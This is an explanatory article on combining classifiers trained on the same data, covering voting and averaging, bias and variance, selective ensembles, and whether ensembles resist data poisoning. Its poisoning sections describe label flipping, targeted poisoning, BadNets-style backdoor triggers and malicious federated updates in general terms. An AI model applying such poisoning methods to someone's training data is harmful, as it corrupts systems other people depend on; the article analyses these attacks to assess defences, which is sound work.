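# Combining classifiers trained on the same data: what it does for unpredictable predictions and for poisoning

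## How models trained on the same data are combined, and why this is recommended against poisoning

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a mail filter sorts messages into legitimate mail, spam and phishing. A training program builds the classifier from examples, each paired with its correct class, called the label. It adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the classifier's answers match most of the labels.

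An ensemble is a set of such models, called members, with a rule that combines their predictions into one. Engineers mostly build ensembles for accuracy, because under favourable conditions the combined prediction is right more often than a single member's. Advocates also claim that combined predictions depend less on chance in training, and that they resist data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Security guidance sometimes bases the second claim on the first, but this inference needs some care because chance and tampering affect a model in different ways.

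### Why two training runs on the same data differ

*A Normative Examination of Ensemble Learning Algorithms* (Pennock, Maynard-Reid and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes classifiers that return only one class, those that rank all the classes, and those that give every class a confidence score. Neural networks normally produce scores, and in most classifiers these are positive numbers that add up to one, such as 0.48 for legitimate, 0.12 for spam and 0.40 for phishing. People tend to read these scores as probabilities, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they are accurate ones. When a model gives a class a score of 0.9, it may be right much less than nine times in ten.

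Training the same network twice on the same examples produces two models that give different scores. Each run starts from random weights and goes through the examples in small batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error on that batch. Many quite different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, and the one a run reaches depends on its starting weights and the steps it took. The resulting models mostly agree on easy inputs, but a small difference in scores is enough to change the answer for an input near the border between two classes.

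The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It typically controls the starting weights, the choice of examples for each batch, and dropout, which randomly switches off units of the network during training (Bethard, 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*). Data augmentation adds another source of chance. It enlarges a training set with alterations such as random rotations, shifts and added noise (Sudhakar, 2024, *Subverting AI's Intellect*). If the program makes these alterations afresh in each run, two runs on the same photographs may never process the same pixels.

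Fixing the seed does not remove all of this variation. Bethard points out that the software library TensorFlow has a history of producing different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. This is partly because computers round after every addition, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the terms. A processor that does thousands of operations in parallel does not always add in the same order. Over many training steps, a difference in the last digit can grow into a visibly different set of weights.

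Producing an ensemble therefore takes little effort, though not necessarily little computing time. One architecture is trained several times with different random seeds, and the resulting models' predictions are combined by vote. Bethard counts this among the safe uses of random seeds. Of the 85 language-processing articles in the survey, 13 used seeds mainly to create ensembles. One of the teams that Bethard quotes combined five networks, and another combined eight.

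### Votes and averages

Suppose five members process the same e-mail and return the scores below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Member | Legitimate | Spam | Phishing | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 | legitimate |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | legitimate |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | legitimate |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | phishing |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | phishing |
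| **Number of votes** | 3 | 0 | 2 | legitimate |
| **Average score** | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | phishing |
| **Weighted average** | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 | legitimate |

Under a majority vote, each member casts one vote for the class it scores highest, and the class with the most votes wins. Here legitimate wins by three to two, so the vote margin, the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, is one. Pennock and colleagues call this rule a plurality vote and keep "majority vote" for the case of two classes, but most writing on machine learning uses the terms more loosely. A stricter system may require an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members, as with three votes out of five here, and otherwise abstain, meaning make no prediction.

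Score averaging takes the mean of each column and picks the class with the highest mean. On this e-mail it picks phishing, with 0.55 against 0.30, so it disagrees with the vote. Members 1 and 2 lean only slightly towards legitimate and member 3 is nearly undecided between legitimate and spam, while members 4 and 5 are close to certain of phishing. A vote ignores these differences in confidence. If members 4 and 5 are responding to a forged sender address, the average gives the better answer, but if they are merely overconfident, two badly scaled models have outweighed three reasonable ones.

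Weighted averaging counts some members' outputs more than others. Sudhakar suggests deriving the weights, which are separate from the weights inside a network, from each model's performance on separate data. The last row of the table gives members 1 to 3 a weight of 0.30 each and members 4 and 5 a weight of 0.05 each, which changes the answer back to legitimate. The answer changes only if each of members 1 to 3 has more than about 4.6 times the weight of each of members 4 and 5. Members that differ only in their random seed usually have similar accuracy, so for them a weighted average will seldom differ much from a plain one. Engineers can also use stacking, which means training a further model to turn the members' outputs into a final answer.

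If a hundredth moves from legitimate to spam in member 3's scores, making them 0.41 and 0.42, its vote goes to spam. Legitimate and phishing are then tied at two votes each, with one for spam, and no class has an absolute majority. (With five members and three classes, a class that leads without an absolute majority always shares the lead.) The average scores barely change.

A voting system therefore needs a rule for ties. It can take the tied class that comes first in a fixed order, choose at random, compare average scores, or abstain. Choosing at random brings back the randomness that the ensemble was meant to remove. A fixed order favours one class in every tie, and the choice of that class matters a good deal in a mail filter. With only two classes, an odd number of members prevents ties.

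The tied count has another odd property. Suppose that someone establishes that the message is not spam, and that each member's spam score drops while its other two scores stay put. Member 3's vote passes to legitimate, which now wins by three to two, although no member's score for legitimate or phishing has changed. Pennock and colleagues show that repairing this costs something elsewhere. They borrow five requirements from the theory of elections:

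- The rule gives a result for every possible set of scores.
- No single member dictates the outcome.
- If all members score one class above another, so does the ensemble.
- The order of two classes does not depend on the scores of a third.
- It makes no difference on what scale each member reports its confidence.

With three or more classes, no rule meets all five conditions. A majority vote is unaffected by the scale of each member's scores, but a third class can change which of two others ranks higher. Averaging prevents the third class from affecting that comparison, but gives more influence to a member that regularly gives 0.95 where the others give 0.6. With two classes, a majority vote meets all five conditions.

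So no way of combining three-class predictions is neutral. A designer worried about sabotage has a separate reason to prefer voting. An attacker who controls one member can make it report any scores, but voting counts that member only once, however extreme its scores are.

### Averaging the weights is something else

These rules all combine the networks' predictions and leave the networks themselves unchanged. Every network has to be trained and then run on every input, so an ensemble of five takes roughly five times as much computation to train and run as one model. Other methods average the networks' corresponding weights to produce a single network. The phrase "model averaging" can be confusing here, because Sudhakar uses it for adding up the predictions.

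Federated learning is a common case of merging models' weights. *Development-time threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used security guidance, describes a central server that sends a model to many devices or organisations. Each updates the model on its own data and sends it back, and the server aggregates the updated models into one. After the merge, the models no longer make separate predictions, so one that disagrees with the rest can't be noticed by comparing their votes. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, warns that participants under an attacker's control can poison the merged model by sending malicious updates.

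Weight averaging also tends to fail on independently trained networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights position by position then combines unrelated units. Federated learning avoids this by starting every participant from the same weights in each round, whereas the members of a seed-based ensemble start from different weights.

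### Three kinds of poisoning

Label flipping gives training examples wrong labels without changing the examples themselves. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, a page by the security company Check Point, gives the example of an attacker who relabels phishing e-mails as legitimate before the next round of training. Degrading a classifier's overall accuracy this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples, according to NIST, and the drop in accuracy usually reveals the attack.

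In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get just one particular input wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Check Point gives the example of a face recognition system that works for everybody except one individual. NIST notes that this attack is easy for someone who also controls the labels, because it takes only a few mislabeled examples that resemble the target. Researchers therefore mostly study the harder case, in which the labels stay correct and the attacker can only alter the examples.

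A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model output the attacker's class whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. NIST identifies BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017, as the first such attack. They stamped a small patch onto some training images and changed the labels of those images to the class they wanted. The network then learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Such a model can perform normally on images without the patch, so routine testing may miss the problem, as Check Point's *What Is AI Data Poisoning?* explains.

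The categories overlap in practice. BadNets flips labels to plant a backdoor. OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who trains an autonomous missile's camera system to mistake houses with white crosses on their doors for fighter planes. It classifies this as targeted data poisoning, although the cross acts as a backdoor trigger. The distinction still matters for an ensemble, because an attack that needs one exact input to be misclassified may be more sensitive to random variation between training runs than an attack that teaches a strong and simple rule.

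### Where the corruption gets in

Whether someone tampered with the data or with the training program makes little practical difference for a single model, but it may matter a great deal for an ensemble, because it determines how many members the attack reaches.

The data that all members learn from can be corrupted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that models take their decision logic from data, so whoever manipulates the data can manipulate the logic. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything. Check Point describes people buying expired web domains that published image collections still point to, and editing wiki pages shortly before a scheduled snapshot so that the false text stays in the archive after moderators have reversed it. One real incident that NIST reports happened at VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files for malware detection, where someone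 submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family and so caused that family to be misclassified. Every model trained on such a collection gets the same poisoned examples, whatever its seed.

One member's training run or weights can also be corrupted while the data stay clean. An attacker might alter the weights of a finished model, or a supplier might deliver a model that already contains a backdoor. NIST describes a more unusual method, the Dropout Attack, in which the attacker manipulates the randomness that dropout uses during training to lower the model's accuracy on chosen classes. Because even untampered runs produce different weights, a customer cannot detect tampering just by repeating the training and checking whether the result matches. NIST names this non-determinism as an obstacle to verifying models from suppliers.

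OWASP uses slightly different categories: data poisoning, manipulation in the development environment, and manipulated models delivered by a supplier. These categories help in deciding whom to keep out of which system, but they don't show how far an attack spreads through an ensemble. A tampered software library that all five training runs load can affect every member, just as poisoned shared data can, while a backdoored supplier model that only one member builds on affects only that member. Here "poisoned model" means a member that someone has made to misbehave by any of these means.

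### The advice in circulation

Check Point recommends ensembles as one of several protections against poisoning. It argues that slightly different models are very unlikely to make the same errors, so a vote among them filters errors out. Under "model averaging", it says that models are unpredictable and that a developer can reduce the unpredictability, "and therefore reduce the risk of data poisoning", by training several models on the same data, combining their predictions and selecting the class with the highest total score.

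The recommendation depends on that "therefore". Nobody disputes that different training runs yield different models, or that adding up their scores evens out some of the differences, depending on how correlated the models' errors are. But Check Point offers no experiment or argument connecting this with poisoned data.

Sudhakar's article, which the professional association ISACA published in January 2024, contains much the same list in much the same order, down to the phishing example, and Check Point's version may well be based on it. Sudhakar justifies model averaging by the random starting weights and claims only that it reduces variance, citing a general tutorial on ensembles. Only the heading above this entry connects it with poisoning. A separate entry on data partitioning, which Check Point's list lacks, advises developers to make sure that the models are *not* all trained on the same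 data, because of the risk of poisoning.

Some forms of partitioning also leave most of the models exposed to poison. One of Sudhakar's suggestions is k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts and trains k models, leaving out a different part each time. With five parts, a poisoned example is in the training data of four of the five models.

OWASP proposes a control called "model ensemble", which differs from model averaging. The developer splits the training set at random, trains one model on each part, and ignores a model whose output deviates from the others, since the deviation may indicate tampering with its share of the data. OWASP notes that the control becomes less effective as the number of poisoned examples grows. For example, if ten poisoned examples fall independently into five equal parts, there is a 52% chance that every part receives at least one. How much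 harm one or two examples do to a model depends on the attack, but there may then be no clean majority to compare a poisoned model against.

A model that deviates from the others may be right or wrong. Members 4 and 5 in the table above disagree with the other three, but if the e-mail is phishing, members 4 and 5 are correct and should be kept.

NIST discusses ensembles more briefly. Against attacks that degrade a whole model, it says a defender can train several models and have them vote, but it doesn't specify what data to train them on. One of the three works it cites for this is Deep Partition Aggregation, which NIST describes in its discussion of backdoors as dividing the training data into disjoint subsets. Someone who read only the shorter passage could easily conclude that the voting provides the protection and that dividing the data is a detail. For targeted poisoning, which NIST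 calls notoriously hard to defend against, it does not list ensembles among the mitigations. It lists access controls, data cleaning, records of where the data came from, and differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example but somewhat reduces accuracy. On its other page about poisoning, Check Point also recommends provenance records, access control, testing and monitoring, but not ensembles.

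The two forms of the advice rest on different assumptions about what poison does. OWASP's control is based on the assumption that a model goes wrong because of the examples it was given, so different models get different examples. Training several models on the same data can help only if they respond differently to the same poisoned examples and enough of them give the right answer to outvote the rest. That is possible because training depends a good deal on chance. It is equally possible that all five models learn the same thing from the poison, in which case the vote would return the attacker's answer.

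## Why combining predictions removes chance variation and keeps shared error

Whether a vote corrects a mistake depends on how many fresh training runs would repeat it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mail company trains its filter a hundred times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tests all hundred filters on two phishing messages. Of the hundred, 80 correctly label message A as phishing, but only 35 do so for message B. A majority vote therefore gets A right and B wrong, and a vote among another hundred filters trained the same way would almost certainly give the same two answers.

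### Errors that recur and errors that come and go

A training procedure's mode prediction for an input is the class that its models predict most often over all random seeds. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) treats it as the answer that an ensemble should reproduce. Calculating it exactly would take an unlimited number of training runs, but a vote among several runs estimates it. The mode prediction doesn't depend on any particular seed, but it can still be wrong, because some procedures reliably produce models that misclassify certain inputs.

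Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* splits a classifier's error into components defined relative to this most frequent answer, the mode prediction. The bias on an input is zero if the mode prediction is right and one if it is wrong. The variance is the share of runs that give a different answer. Message A has a bias of zero and a variance of 0.20, and message B has a bias of one and a variance of 0.35. Domingos takes the most frequent answer over different training sets, while Black and colleagues apply the same definitions to random seeds. A third component, noise, covers inputs whose correct label is uncertain, which the examples below leave out.

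On message A, the mode prediction is correct, and variance causes all the errors because only the 20% of filters that depart from that prediction are wrong. On message B, the mode prediction is wrong, so the 35% of filters that get the message right do so because of variance. Removing the variance lowers the error on A from 20% to zero but raises the error on B from 65% to 100%. When Domingos trained decision trees of varying depth on 30 data sets, the errors that variance prevented on inputs like B typically offset a large fraction of those it caused on inputs like A. With more than two classes, variance helps less on inputs like B, because a run that departs from one wrong answer may give another wrong answer.

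*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) lists five competing definitions of bias and variance for classification. For numerical predictions, the expected squared error is simply the squared bias plus the variance, where bias here means the distance between the average prediction and the correct value. Reducing the variance without changing the bias therefore always reduces the error.

### Averaging the scores

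Let s² be the variance of the score that one member gives to "phishing" for a particular message, meaning the score's average squared distance from its mean. Let r be the correlation between two members' scores, which is zero if the scores are independent and one if they always rise and fall together.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. With n members there are n variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of r·s² each. Dividing the sum by n, to turn it into an average, divides its variance by n²:

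variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

The same formula works for votes if a correct vote counts as one and a wrong vote as zero. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives it by the same steps. If each member is right with probability p, then s² is p(1 − p).

Suppose s² is 0.04, so that a single member's score typically lies about 0.2 from its mean, and r is 0.25. With ten members, the first term is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 and the second is 0.75 × 0.04 / 10 = 0.003, for a total of 0.013. With a hundred members, the total is 0.0103. Adding more members can't bring it below 0.01, because the first term doesn't depend on n.

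If the training data and the message are fixed, models with independent seeds have uncorrelated scores, so r is zero and the variance of their average falls as s²/n. The scores become correlated when the training data can vary as well. If the company collected its training mail afresh and trained ten new filters on it, each score would be an overall mean, plus a shift caused by the new data, plus a shift caused by that filter's own seed. The ten filters would share the data shift but not the seed shift. If the two shifts are independent, with variances of 0.01 and 0.03, each score has a variance of 0.04 and the correlation between any two filters' scores is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, as in the example.

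So the floor of 0.01 is the variance that comes from the data. In practice the company has only one training set, and any peculiarity of that set looks like bias, because every new filter reproduces it on average. Whether this error is counted as variance or bias, training more filters on the same data doesn't change it. The same is true of error from anything else the filters share, such as a pretrained model they all start from.

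Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, observed the independent case in a language model. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question of GPQA, a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning, and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. All the answers came from one trained model, so they shared whatever it had learned wrongly. The experiment is therefore a good check of the arithmetic, but it doesn't measure how much of a classifier's error would change if it were retrained with a new seed.

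### Counting votes

Voting has a more abrupt effect than averaging. Suppose there are two classes, and each of 11 members independently gives the wrong answer with probability p. The vote is wrong if at least six members are wrong. The probability that exactly k members are wrong is the number of ways to choose k members out of 11, times p^k, times (1 − p)^(11 − k). Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives the probability that the vote is wrong. The table gives this probability for other numbers of members.

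| Chance that one member gives the wrong answer | Vote of 3 | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Majority voting makes a wrong answer less likely when each member's probability p of giving it is below one half, and more likely when p is above one half. At p = 0.3, a vote of 101 members contains about 30 wrong votes on average, give or take five, so the 51 needed for a wrong result are very unlikely. At p = 0.6, the average is about 61 wrong votes, so a correct result is unlikely. Adding members strengthens both effects because the gap between the expected number of wrong votes and half the total grows in proportion to the number of members, n, while the typical fluctuation grows only with the square root of n.

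The threshold of one half is exact only for two classes. With three or more, a large vote almost always goes to the most frequent class, even if fewer than half of the runs predict it. If 45% of runs give the correct class and the rest split 30% to 25% between two wrong ones, a single run is wrong more often than not, but a large ensemble is almost always right. Leo Breiman, a statistician who worked on ensembles in the 1990s, called a learner "order-correct" on an input where its most frequent prediction is the correct class. In Domingos's terms, the learner's bias on that input is zero. Score averaging instead converges to the class with the highest mean score, which may not be the most frequent prediction.

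The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic in 1785 for a group that decides between two alternatives by majority. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives the modern assumptions of his jury theorem: all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. For odd numbers of voters, the probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows and approaches one. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong than right, that probability falls toward zero.

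Lars Hansen and Peter Salamon extended the result to neural networks in 1990. According to *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), they proved that adding networks can reduce the expected error on an example to zero, provided that the networks' average error rate on that example is below 50% and they err independently. The paper adds that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. When members differ only in their seed, the independence assumption does hold for any one input with the training data fixed, because independent seeds produce independent votes. But the error rate on that input may be above 50%, as it is for message B.

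The vote count also shows how far to trust a particular result. If independent members are each right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), a formula given in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of the cases that end eight to six. For a given p, the probability depends only on the margin, so a three-to-two vote among five such advisers is right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser alone.

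### Members that fail together

Errors that are independent on each single input can still be correlated across a whole test set, because inputs that are hard for one member tend to be hard for the others. Suppose that 90 of every 100 messages behave like A and 10 behave like B. A single filter is wrong on 24.5% of them. A vote of 11 is wrong on about 1% of the messages like A and 85% of those like B, or 9.6% overall. Voting cuts the total error by more than half but raises the error on the messages like B. A developer who checks only overall accuracy will miss that increase, which matters if an attacker supplied those messages.

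Adding more members to this ensemble helps only briefly. The total error falls to about 9.2% with 17 members, because the vote is still removing errors on messages like A faster than it adds them on messages like B. After that, almost no error remains on messages like A, while error on messages like B keeps rising. The total returns to 9.6% with about 30 members and then approaches 10%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as the number of members grows, the error of a two-way vote approaches the share of cases in which a member is right less than half the time.

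People often summarise shared error as an effective number of members, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n members whose votes have a correlation of r. This number can never exceed 1/r. In the worked example of averaging, ten members with a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to about three independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to four. *Odds Law* notes that at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand members concentrate no better than about ten independent ones.

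The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, but it is a poor guide to how often the vote is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the accuracy of a correlated vote by putting the effective number into a bell-curve approximation. Across the mixture of messages like A and B, the correlation between two filters' errors is about 0.1. For 11 filters, the approximation gives an error of 8%, reasonably close to the true 9.6%, but for an unlimited number it gives 3% when the true error is 10%. The average correlation is low because most messages are easy, so it doesn't show that the majority gets one tenth of them wrong every time.

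A vote can in principle be worse than its members. Suppose three filters classify 100 messages. On 30 of the messages exactly two filters are wrong, with the errors spread evenly among the filters, and on the rest all three are right. Each filter is then wrong on 20 messages, but the vote is wrong on 30. With larger ensembles the vote's error can approach twice the average member's, though Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, regard such cases as pathological. They prove that voting does no harm on average if the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that inputs on which a given minority of members err are at least as common as inputs on which the corresponding majority err. This condition held across the tasks they tested. But it applies to the test set as a whole, so voting can still turn an occasional error on an individual input into a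 permanent one.

Combining classifiers can help even when their errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. All three use the same underlying language model, with different examples or context in the input. Only 24–30% of each classifier's errors are unique to it. With three voters and two classes, the vote can correct only those errors, because at least one other classifier shares each of the rest. The vote was still more accurate, at 87.7%, than any of the classifiers alone. The classifiers differed because their designers gave them different inputs, so this result is not evidence about changing the seed alone. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about algorithms that infer causes from data.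 These algorithms all receive the same data and work on similar principles, so one can't expect their votes to be independent, and the paper suggests combining methods that are as diverse as possible.

### How many members are worth training

A developer can predict much of the benefit from how often the members disagree. Theisen and colleagues divide the average disagreement rate between two members by the average error rate of one, and prove that for competent ensembles this ratio is the largest fraction of the error that voting can remove. If the members are wrong on 5% of inputs and two of them typically disagree on 2%, the ratio is 0.4, so the vote removes at most 40% of the error and is still wrong on at least 3% of inputs. For two classes, the fraction removed is also at least the ratio minus one, which is informative only when members disagree more often than they err.

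Their experiments show that combining models helps less when the models are large enough to fit every training example, except for ensembles of decision trees. Many current neural networks are that large. Networks that fit the same training set perfectly have all fitted any wrong labels it contains.

In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2024) studied how the error of a vote changes as the ensemble grows. They focus on the rate at which two randomly drawn members are both wrong on the same input. They conjecture that, for independently trained networks that fit their training data perfectly, the vote's error is at most about four thirds of this rate. They have not proved this, though all but one of the perfectly fitting models in their comparison stayed within the limit. The invented mixture of messages happens to stay within it too. Two random filters are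 both wrong on 7.8% of the messages, which puts the limit at about 10.4%, and a very large vote is wrong on 10%.

They also prove that disagreement within an ensemble of n members grows roughly as (n − 1)/n. If one draws two members at random with repeats allowed, one draw in n pairs a model with itself, which gives no disagreement. Three members therefore show about 67% of the disagreement of an unlimited ensemble, five show 80%, ten show 90% and twenty show 95%. The part of the estimated vote error that depends on ensemble size follows the same curve, so doubling the computation by going from five members to ten closes only half of the remaining gap to an unlimited ensemble.

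Because of this regularity, a developer can train three networks, measure their errors and disagreements, and estimate the error rates of larger ensembles. Kim and colleagues tried this with two standard image classifiers, ResNet18 and MobileNet, on five collections of small images, and their estimates came very close to the actual error rates. A developer can therefore judge whether a fourth or a tenth network is worth training before training it.

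Older work on decision trees recommends combining somewhat more models, but trees also take much less computation to train. Davidson and Fan, in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, report that averaging 30 randomly structured trees is usually satisfactory and that ten already do better than one conventional tree. They also flipped 20% of the training labels at random in five data sets, and 30 random trees had a lower average error than a single conventional tree on all five. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the single tree was built by a different method. It also doesn't test poisoning, because an attacker can choose flips that all push predictions in the same direction, while random flips partly cancel out among many similar examples.

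These recommendations concern accuracy over a whole test set, and making one particular prediction stable can take far more models. If training runs split 55 to 45 on an input, the majority vote of 11 models differs from the more common prediction 37% of the time, and it takes about 270 models to reduce this to 5%. Few people will train 270 networks to settle one borderline case, so Black and colleagues let a small ensemble abstain when its vote is too close.

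## Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Black and colleagues want retrained models to agree with each other. If a bank retrains its credit model with new random seeds, for instance, an applicant should not get a different answer. Their selective ensemble therefore tries to return the mode prediction, which is the one that training produces most often across random seeds. It abstains when the vote is too close by a statistical test.

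### The test

A selective ensemble of n members works as follows:

1. The developer trains n models on the same data, each with its own randomly drawn seed.
2. Each model votes on the input, and the program counts the votes for every class.
3. The program takes the two classes with the most votes. It calculates how likely fair coin tosses between them would be to give a split at least this uneven, in either direction. This is a two-sided binomial test.
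4. If that probability is no higher than a chosen threshold α, normally 5%, the ensemble returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains.

Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. In 22 of them, one side comes up at least nine times, so a 9–1 vote has a probability of about 0.02 and passes. One side comes up at least eight times in 112 outcomes, a probability of about 0.11, so the ensemble abstains on an 8–2 vote. Larger ensembles need a smaller share of the votes, such as 12 out of 15 or 15 out of 20. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2/32, or 0.0625.

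The test counts only the votes for the two most popular classes. If eight members choose one class and the other two choose two different classes, the test compares eight votes with one, and the ensemble makes a prediction. If the other two choose the same class as each other, the test compares eight votes with two, and the ensemble abstains.

The test is so strict that a small selective ensemble often abstains even when the mode prediction is hardly in doubt. In the earlier mail example, 80% of the filters label message A correctly, but a selective ensemble of ten such filters returns the correct label only 38% of the time and abstains in almost all other cases. With twenty filters, it returns the correct label 80% of the time.

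### What the guarantees cover

Let g(x) be the mode prediction for an input x. Black and colleagues prove that for every x

Pr[the ensemble makes a prediction, and it differs from g(x)] ≤ α

The probability refers to a new ensemble trained with fresh seeds. Abstaining never violates the guarantee, so α is not the error rate among the predictions the ensemble makes. If the models split 51 to 49 on some input, an ensemble of ten makes a prediction only about 2% of the time, which is well within the guarantee, but about four in ten of those predictions go against the mode.

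Another guarantee compares two ensembles trained independently. Let β be an upper limit on the average share of inputs on which an ensemble abstains. Then, averaged over inputs,

Pr[the two ensembles give different outputs] ≤ 2(α + β)

The outputs can differ only if at least one ensemble abstains or returns something other than the mode prediction. Each ensemble abstains with probability at most β and returns a different prediction with probability at most α, so the two outputs differ with probability at most 2(α + β). With α at 5% and an abstention rate of 2.4%, this bound is 14.8%. Lowering α makes the ensemble abstain more often, so a developer who wants both α and the abstention rate to be small has to train more members.

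Neither formula uses the correct label. In the mail example, 65% of the filters misclassify message B, a phishing message. Suppose they all call it legitimate. A selective ensemble of ten then returns this wrong answer about 9% of the time and otherwise nearly always abstains. The wrong answer becomes more frequent as the ensemble grows, reaching 25% with twenty members and more than 80% with a hundred. The guarantee holds at every size because "legitimate" is the mode prediction. The test limits only the variance described earlier, not the bias.

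### Results on seven datasets

Black and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets and two image datasets. The tabular datasets cover German borrowers, Taiwanese borrowers, incomes from the US census (the Adult dataset), brain recordings of seizures, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The image datasets show clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colon tissue. They trained 500 networks on each tabular dataset and 200 on each image dataset, changing only the random seed.

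From these networks they drew 24 single models and 24 ensembles of each size (ten for the image datasets). They then compared the predictions of every pair on the test data and counted an input as unstable if any pair disagreed on it. This measure is demanding because even if only 3% of all models depart from the usual answer on an input, there is about an even chance that at least one of 24 does.

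The table gives the results as percentages of the test data. "Ordinary" ensembles always return the class with the most votes, and the last column counts only predictions that the selective ensemble made.

| Dataset | Unstable, single models | Unstable, ordinary votes of 20 | Abstentions, 10 members | Abstentions, 20 members | Wrong, ordinary vote of 20 | Wrong, selective vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
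| German credit | 57.0 | 15.5 | 29.1 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Adult | 8.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Seizure | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Warfarin | 9.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 31.2 | 29.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1 or 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Colon tissue | 3.7 or 6.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

(Black and colleagues give two different figures for single models on the image datasets.)

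Ordinary voting removes most of the instability, and abstention removes the rest. No two selective ensembles contradicted each other on any dataset. Ensembles of five couldn't have done so, because they abstained on every input. For ensembles of ten, the result is roughly what to expect from such a strict test. Even on an input that splits the models evenly, only about one pair of ensembles in 4,300 would make contradictory predictions. The ensembles also came from one pool of networks, so some pairs shared members, which made them slightly more alike than ensembles trained from scratch.

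The last two columns show that stable predictions are not necessarily accurate. About half of the predictions that the selective ensembles withheld would have been wrong, so abstaining removes some errors. But most errors occur when the vote is not close. The warfarin ensembles never predict different dose groups for the same patient, yet they put 30% of patients in the wrong group.

Abstention rates also differ between groups. With twenty members, the German credit ensemble abstained on 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones, and the Adult ensemble abstained on 3.0% of men and 1.3% of women.

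Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Black and colleagues measured how strongly each feature of an applicant, such as the size of the loan, affected a model's output. For the same German applicant, two models shared on average only 1.4 of their five most influential features. This is close to the average of 1.0 shared by two different applicants under one model. Averaging these measurements over the members of an ensemble made them considerably more consistent.

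Later work on language models supports the main finding. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) fine-tuned language models with different seeds for tasks such as judging film reviews and predicting incomes. For each task and type of model, they kept 100 models of similar accuracy and drew ensembles of 1 to 30 from them. Their system refers a case to a human if the average score is close to the border between the classes, or if small changes to the model's internal representation of the input change the scores a lot. As the ensembles grew, their referrals became more like those of all 100 models combined, and fewer wrong predictions went unreviewed than with a single model.

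Because this method uses scores instead of vote counts, even an ensemble of three can make predictions, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how smoothly the models respond to changes in the input. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that models may all agree on a wrong answer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same limit for ensembles of two, five and ten models, which improved correctness only on inputs where the members disagreed.

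### Removing one training example

Black and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed seed, leaving one randomly chosen example out of each network's training data. This made single models unstable on 26% of the German credit test data and on 3% to 7% of the other test sets. Ordinary voting among twenty networks reduced this to 7% for German credit and to between 1% and 3% elsewhere. Selective ensembles again never made conflicting predictions, and with twenty members they abstained on 8% of the German credit data and at most 2.3% of any other test set.

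In this experiment, each example is missing from hardly more than one member, and the others still learn from it. Leaving it out therefore acts like a new seed, creating a difference between members that a vote can cancel. An example that an attacker adds to the shared training set reaches all ten members, so the experiment doesn't show that a vote withstands tampering with a single example.

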